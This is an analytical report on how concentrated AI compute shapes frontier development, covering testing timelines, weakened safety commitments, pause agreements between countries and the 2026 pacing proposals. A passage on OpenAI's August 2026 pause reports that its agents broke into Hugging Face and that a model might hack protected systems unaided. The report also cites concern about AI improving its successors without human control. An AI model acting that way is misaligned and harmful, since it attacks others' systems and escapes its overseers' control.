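The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Better tools could explain part of the reduction, but some problems emerge only when people spend a long time with a model.

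Several companies have also released models before publishing safety reports, or without publishing one at all.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | About three weeks later | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | It wasn't a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | About six weeks later | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

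Grok 4, which xAI trained at Colossus, is the case most closely connected to a large cluster. But a late report doesn't prove that the tests were short, and none of these explanations involves a rival's compute.

Safeguards can also be missing when a developer uses a model internally. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that AI governance researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said developers had often failed to deploy internal safeguards. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum, starting at 10 days, for how long a developer must test a new model before using it for its own work.

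### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies take into account what their competitors do. In October 2024 Anthropic added a note saying that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, because the measures would achieve little if only one company used them.

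OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 that allows it to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the decision publicly, and that it would still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models if its safety measures weren't ready. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave *Time* much the same reason, saying it made little sense for the company to bind only itself while competitors pressed ahead.

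These changes are the clearest evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because the companies say so. The changes don't show that anyone has used the clauses to remove a safeguard. The OpenAI clause also depends on a rival's release, so a larger cluster alone wouldn't trigger it. Anthropic's 2024 note was broader, since a rival's new cluster could help show that the rival was about to pass a threshold.

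### How much compute goes to safety?

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

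Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised compute would quickly have become a smaller share of its total, because the promise applied only to compute already secured in 2023. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of that year and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. A fifth of 0.2 gigawatts is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 per cent of the later total. OpenAI may have been counting capacity it had ordered but not yet received, in which case the promise was larger.

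The same growth shows how a bigger cluster could help safety research, since the amount of compute spent on safety can rise even as its share falls. If OpenAI had devoted 5 per cent of its capacity, the share in Gan's model, to safety at the end of 2025, that would have been 0.095 gigawatts, more than twice a fifth of its 2023 capacity.

None of the leading developers appears to have published the share of its resources devoted to safety in 2025 or 2026. Such a figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and easier to sell. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had moved resources towards safety in August 2026, but there is no public figure for how much compute this involved.

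### Can a developer spend its lead on caution?

A developer with a comfortable lead has more time for testing. All the models include this effect in some form. In the 2013 model, the leader takes more precautions as its advantage grows, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader may stop completely. By this argument, a developer that cares about safety should build the largest cluster it can, then use the time it gains to work on safety.

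The available leads are short, though. Having ten times a rival's compute is worth up to about 11 months, but Colossus 2's advantage over the next-largest site was worth a little over two months. A developer three months ahead could spend three months on extra testing, but its rival would then have caught up. The developer would also have to trust its own estimate of the lead, and would be tempted to keep part of the lead in reserve.

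Caution by one lab also has a limited effect in Gan's model. If one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two slow theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same restraint by all three labs would achieve.

The clearest case of a developer delaying a release because it was ahead is Anthropic, which trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, the company said it had begun offering Claude to customers now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

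OpenAI's seven-month wait before releasing GPT-4 is a weaker example, because the company didn't attribute the wait to its lead. Its safety report discussed the danger of speeding up a race. Forecasters OpenAI had consulted predicted that waiting another six months, or publicising the model more quietly, would reduce that danger, but the company released GPT-4 without the extra delay.

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed down for a different reason. Tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the highest level of risk in its safety policy. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant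 to release and postponed its largest planned run (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*).

OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had paused any development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its best public model was about three months behind Anthropic's at the end of that month, so a public lead can't explain the pause, although Astra itself may have been ahead. The company's policy required it to act at that level of risk, and its agents had just broken into Hugging Face. The policy and the embarrassment of the break-in seem to have mattered more than OpenAI's competitive position. The pause would also have shortened any lead by only about half a month.

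Anthropic may have provided a more direct example on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had ranked first on two major comparisons of models in late summer and autumn. According to Time, it had also said in its February policy that it would delay development if it believed it was leading and the risk of catastrophe was significant. The rankings and the policy are consistent with a leader using its advantage to be more cautious, but Anthropic gave the pace of development as its reason, and its lead may have been incidental.

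A pause in releases also doesn't stop a developer from training better models and using them internally. Rivals would then know less about its lead, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model this secrecy makes it harder for either side to hold back.

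## Does concentrated compute make frontier AI easier to control?

A training cluster is harder to hide than the model trained on it. Satellites can measure the largest sites, and few companies own them, so a government that wants to inspect or slow frontier AI might find it easier to start with the hardware. But concentrated compute also gives those companies power over everyone who needs their chips, and governments have come to depend on their investment.

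### Who has the compute?

In Pilz and colleagues' data, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to more than 80 per cent in 2025. The performance of leading government and university systems grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for companies' leading systems. At those rates, the ratio between the two grows about eightfold in six years.

The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing capacity in the sample and China 15 per cent. Britain, Germany and Japan, all long-standing supercomputing powers, had very little. The sample covers a small part of the world's capacity, though Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is broadly representative. It also records where the machines are, but their users may be elsewhere, since a company in London can rent a cluster in Texas.

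AI compute is less concentrated than frontier model development. The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A rule that covered only them would reach nearly every frontier model but would miss most of the world's AI chips, including some that another developer could rent.

### China and export controls

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That is roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, about what xAI had at Colossus 1 in September 2024, so Horinger is around two years behind the largest American site. But one site is weak evidence of a country's total capacity, and Chinese companies could spread their chips over many smaller sites.

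Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Horinger runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. It is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the export controls, because China's leading AI companies earn a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic and would probably buy fewer chips even without the controls.

Export controls keep most frontier developers in one country, which makes that country's rules more powerful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports keeping the controls while the United States seeks an agreement with China on AI safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disagreed with Amodei about China all year, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026).

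Chip controls don't stop methods from spreading. In 2026 Chinese models were less than a year behind American ones despite using far less training compute, so if American developers alone stopped for a year, Chinese developers would probably pass them.

### Compute as a trigger for rules

Compute appeals to regulators because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, when there is no model to test. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish test results and explain how they evaluate catastrophic risks.

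The table compares that threshold, and a lower one, with Epoch AI's estimates for four models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? | Capability compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | – |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Higher |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Much lower |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Higher |

California's threshold covers Grok 4 but apparently not GPT-5, which scored higher. The estimate of GPT-5's training compute is speculative, and the model would exceed the threshold if the true figure were about 50 per cent higher. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4, but not Kimi K2.5.

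A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match the ability of a 10²⁶ FLOP model two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation lowers the compute needed further. Compute is therefore better for choosing which companies to examine than for judging how dangerous a model is.

A Californian bill, SB 27, would limit the percentage of compute that some developers can use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months, including staff pay. Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsors and support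 the bill.

A percentage limit on R&D compute could hurt a developer that has fewer chips but uses a larger share of them for research. In 2025 Anthropic devoted about 60 per cent of its compute to R&D and OpenAI about half. A 40 per cent limit would force Anthropic to cut its R&D compute by a third and OpenAI by only a fifth, and OpenAI's advantage would grow from less than a month to nearly two months. A developer with few customers might rent a rival the chips it couldn't legally use for research.

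### The costs of concentration

When a few companies own the compute for a general-purpose technology, they decide who can use it and on what terms. A capacity shortage at Google delayed some of Meta's AI projects, and Anthropic depends on Colossus chips that SpaceX can take back at short notice from early 2027. SpaceX has a commercial reason to keep the lease, but its ability to end it gives it leverage over a rival's service.

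University and government researchers can't train a frontier model to check a company's claims. They have to ask for access, and the company can limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment in October. Amodei wants the law to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. That would help a small number of approved evaluators, but other researchers would still lack the compute to repeat their work.

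Governments also have an economic reason to hesitate to restrict a large developer. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4 per cent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 per cent, according to Epoch AI. A regulator that stopped a major training run could face complaints from investors, builders and local officials as well as the developer.

Voters, however, can press for tougher data-centre rules. Parekh notes that candidates who promised them won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia in November. IFP, an American policy think tank, worries that a backlash against AI could produce poorly reasoned policies, such as broad bans on new data centres. Such a ban would be easy to enforce because the sites are so visible, but it would not affect chips already running.

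### How long could two countries pause?

Inspectors can count chips, but the number of chips keeps growing even if nobody trains a better model. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies what this growth does to an agreement between two countries to stop improving AI while continuing safety research. One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower's progress comes from its own research and from ideas that spread from the leader:

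follower's progress = *a* + δ × capability gap

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that closes each month through spreading ideas. If only the leader stops, that second source of progress shrinks as the gap closes. When *a* is constant, the follower catches up after:

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ δ

In this formula, *u* is how much faster the follower gains from the leader's ideas than from its own research when the leader stops. When *u* is 4, the catch-up time is about twice the original lead. Gan therefore gives the follower 12 months to catch up at the start, based on a judgement by the AI Futures Project.

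If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the follower can catch up faster if it waits before cheating. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a secret project that starts a year into the pause can do research twice as fast as one that starts when the pause begins.

In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond, but 1.0 if the other catches it in time and both return to racing. If the chance of getting caught in time is *q*, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*q*. Monitoring would therefore discourage cheating in this example when *q* is above about 32 per cent, because the expected payoff is then lower than the 2.5 from complying.

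Let *m* be the monthly rate at which inspectors would detect cheating, and *w* the number of months before it is too late to respond. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This chance must be at least about 32%, so *m* must be at least 0.383 ÷ *w*. Each country loses 27 × *m* from monitoring and won't accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating, so *m* can't exceed 0.056.

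| Month of the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The two limits on *m* meet when catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the price of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling the price would rule it out from the start. If the countries also verified that the follower was doing as much safety research as the leader, the agreement could last until month 25.5. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, it would last only until month 10.9.

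Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. The agreement also discourages cheating without preventing it. Even at the required level of monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Gan counts the follower as successful once it passes the leader's paused systems, although in the model the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting.

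The result shows why a compute gap between countries would help an agreement last. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement would never be worth its cost at the standard monitoring price. Gan's main follower does research as if it had only 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, whereas estimates for Chinese training runs suggest 6 to 9 per cent. In one of Gan's cases, which corresponds to about 7 per cent, the agreement lasts only eight months. Training runs are an imperfect guide to research capacity, but the 18.9 months may be too optimistic for the United States and China.

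Gan also compares ways to slow the follower. Halving the growth of its research capacity, a rough stand-in for export controls, lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. Halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread lengthens it to 14.9 months. In this model, protecting methods delays the follower more than restricting chips does. This result depends on the assumption that the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, a share that nobody has measured directly.

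### How fast to proceed if safety research might not work

A country that slows down for safety also needs to know how much safety it gains from each month of delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that makes two promises without knowing how productive safety research will be. The first is to keep the industry's total risk of catastrophe below 4.8 per cent a month. The second is to delay no stage of AI development by more than a year, so that a foreign rival can't overtake.

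The scenario comes from Gan's model of competing labs, in which an 18-month takeoff carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe at full speed. Gan sets the standard productivity of safety research so that a 12-month delay would reduce the risk to 40 per cent, then asks how far that productivity could fall before the two promises became incompatible.

Without safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would need to halve the danger about 5.8 times. At standard productivity, with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, including the permitted year of delay. If research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the standard (17.2 ÷ 30), no rule can keep the model within the danger limit without delaying it by more than a year.

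That calculation leaves no compute for improving the AI, so Gan also describes a plan that would work in practice. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety research while its compute quadruples. It can then repeat its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The lab can keep both promises under this plan if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the standard. Gan leaves the question open for productivity between 57 and 69 per cent.

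At 69 per cent productivity, the plan leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, and customers get no service for 30 months. They would lose only 13 per cent of the service's value over five years, because the lab returns to normal once development is complete. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least at the standard level, a plan with 7.5 months of initial safety research would reduce that loss to 4.1 per cent. Better evidence about which safety methods work could therefore make the loss from regulation much smaller.

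Compute left unused during a pause can also speed up development afterwards, a problem known as a compute overhang. Gan considers a case where the lab learns nothing from safety research. Pausing for a year at the start adds 0.028 to the lab's cumulative hazard during the wait. When the lab resumes, it has more compute and spends less time at each dangerous stage, which lowers the hazard by 0.201. The overall risk falls by nearly 5 percentage points.

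The pause helps only if it comes before month 12.8. After that, the danger of waiting with a more dangerous system outweighs the benefit of faster progress later. Gan also assumes that the danger of advancing grows in proportion to speed. If it grows faster than that, an overhang could turn a useful pause into a harmful one. The AI Futures Project warns that this could happen when an international agreement ends and a large stock of unused chips becomes available at once.

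Gan's model uses the year's grace in place of a rival. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, where the rival keeps developing, a risk ceiling lowers the leading country's own risk from 75 to 65 per cent but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent. The leader slows down most near the end, so the less careful follower catches up when systems are very capable. Limiting capability research to 5 per cent of compute and reserving 25 per cent for safety gives a global risk of only 41 per cent. This supports rules based on compute, but inspectors would have to tell safety research from capability research, which is harder than telling training from inference.

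### The 2026 proposals

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown. IFP, which assessed the case for having that option, supports some preparation. It found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but said people understand much less about how much such automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It also called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies.

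In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's November essay proposed legislation that would require developers to assess the risks of their internal models as well as their products. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei had earlier considered limiting the compute used for capability research, but now prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards, according to Parekh.

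The plan also includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next one (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). The wait is meant to prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human control. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which could get longer (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

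OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on capability the same day, but without a role for government. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested that developers set some of these limits by pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that this measure doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning. A developer could stay within the limit and still make its model much better at writing software.

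David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. In September he had told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He would rather make companies pay for the harm their products cause than require them to get approval in advance, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability may work for ordinary accidents, but no company could pay for the kind of catastrophe in Gan's models.

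Thompson (2026) accepts in *Frontier Overhangs* that the leading developers may be sincere but argues that a slower pace would also help them strategically. Critics at the AI Futures Project think Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants developers to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a joint slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might build advanced AI first.

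### What would the rules do to a developer with less compute?

The proposals would affect a developer that is behind on compute in different ways.

| Proposal | Likely effect on a developer that is behind |
|---|---|
| Tools for pacing (employees' letter) | None until governments use them; a joint pause would then give it time to finish clusters |
| Outside testing (Amodei) | Similar testing costs to the leader's, paid from less revenue |
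| Power to block risky training (Amodei) | Can catch up while the leader waits at a threshold, then needs equally good safeguards |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days (Amodei) | Gains some time on the leader, but waits too if the rule covers its own models |
| Liability instead of approval (Sacks) | No delay, but one large claim could ruin it |

The wait would probably shrink a lead by less than the length of the wait. If AI help has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, as METR's findings suggest, a developer that lost all of that help for 90 days would fall about 45 days behind. In practice it would lose less, because it could keep using its older models. Still, 45 days is close to the two-month advantage Colossus 2 had over the next-largest site. If every developer had to wait equally long for each new model, followers would gain much less.

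Sacks's charge therefore fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. A wait or a capability threshold would usually affect the leader first, and Anthropic was at or near the top of the rankings when Amodei proposed them. Testing costs would favour large developers, but they are probably small compared with the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt cluster. The power to block training carries a greater risk of capture, because a well-connected developer could persuade the agency that its own safeguards were good enough and a smaller rival's were not. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. That process would also need evaluators who don't depend on the leading developers for money or compute.
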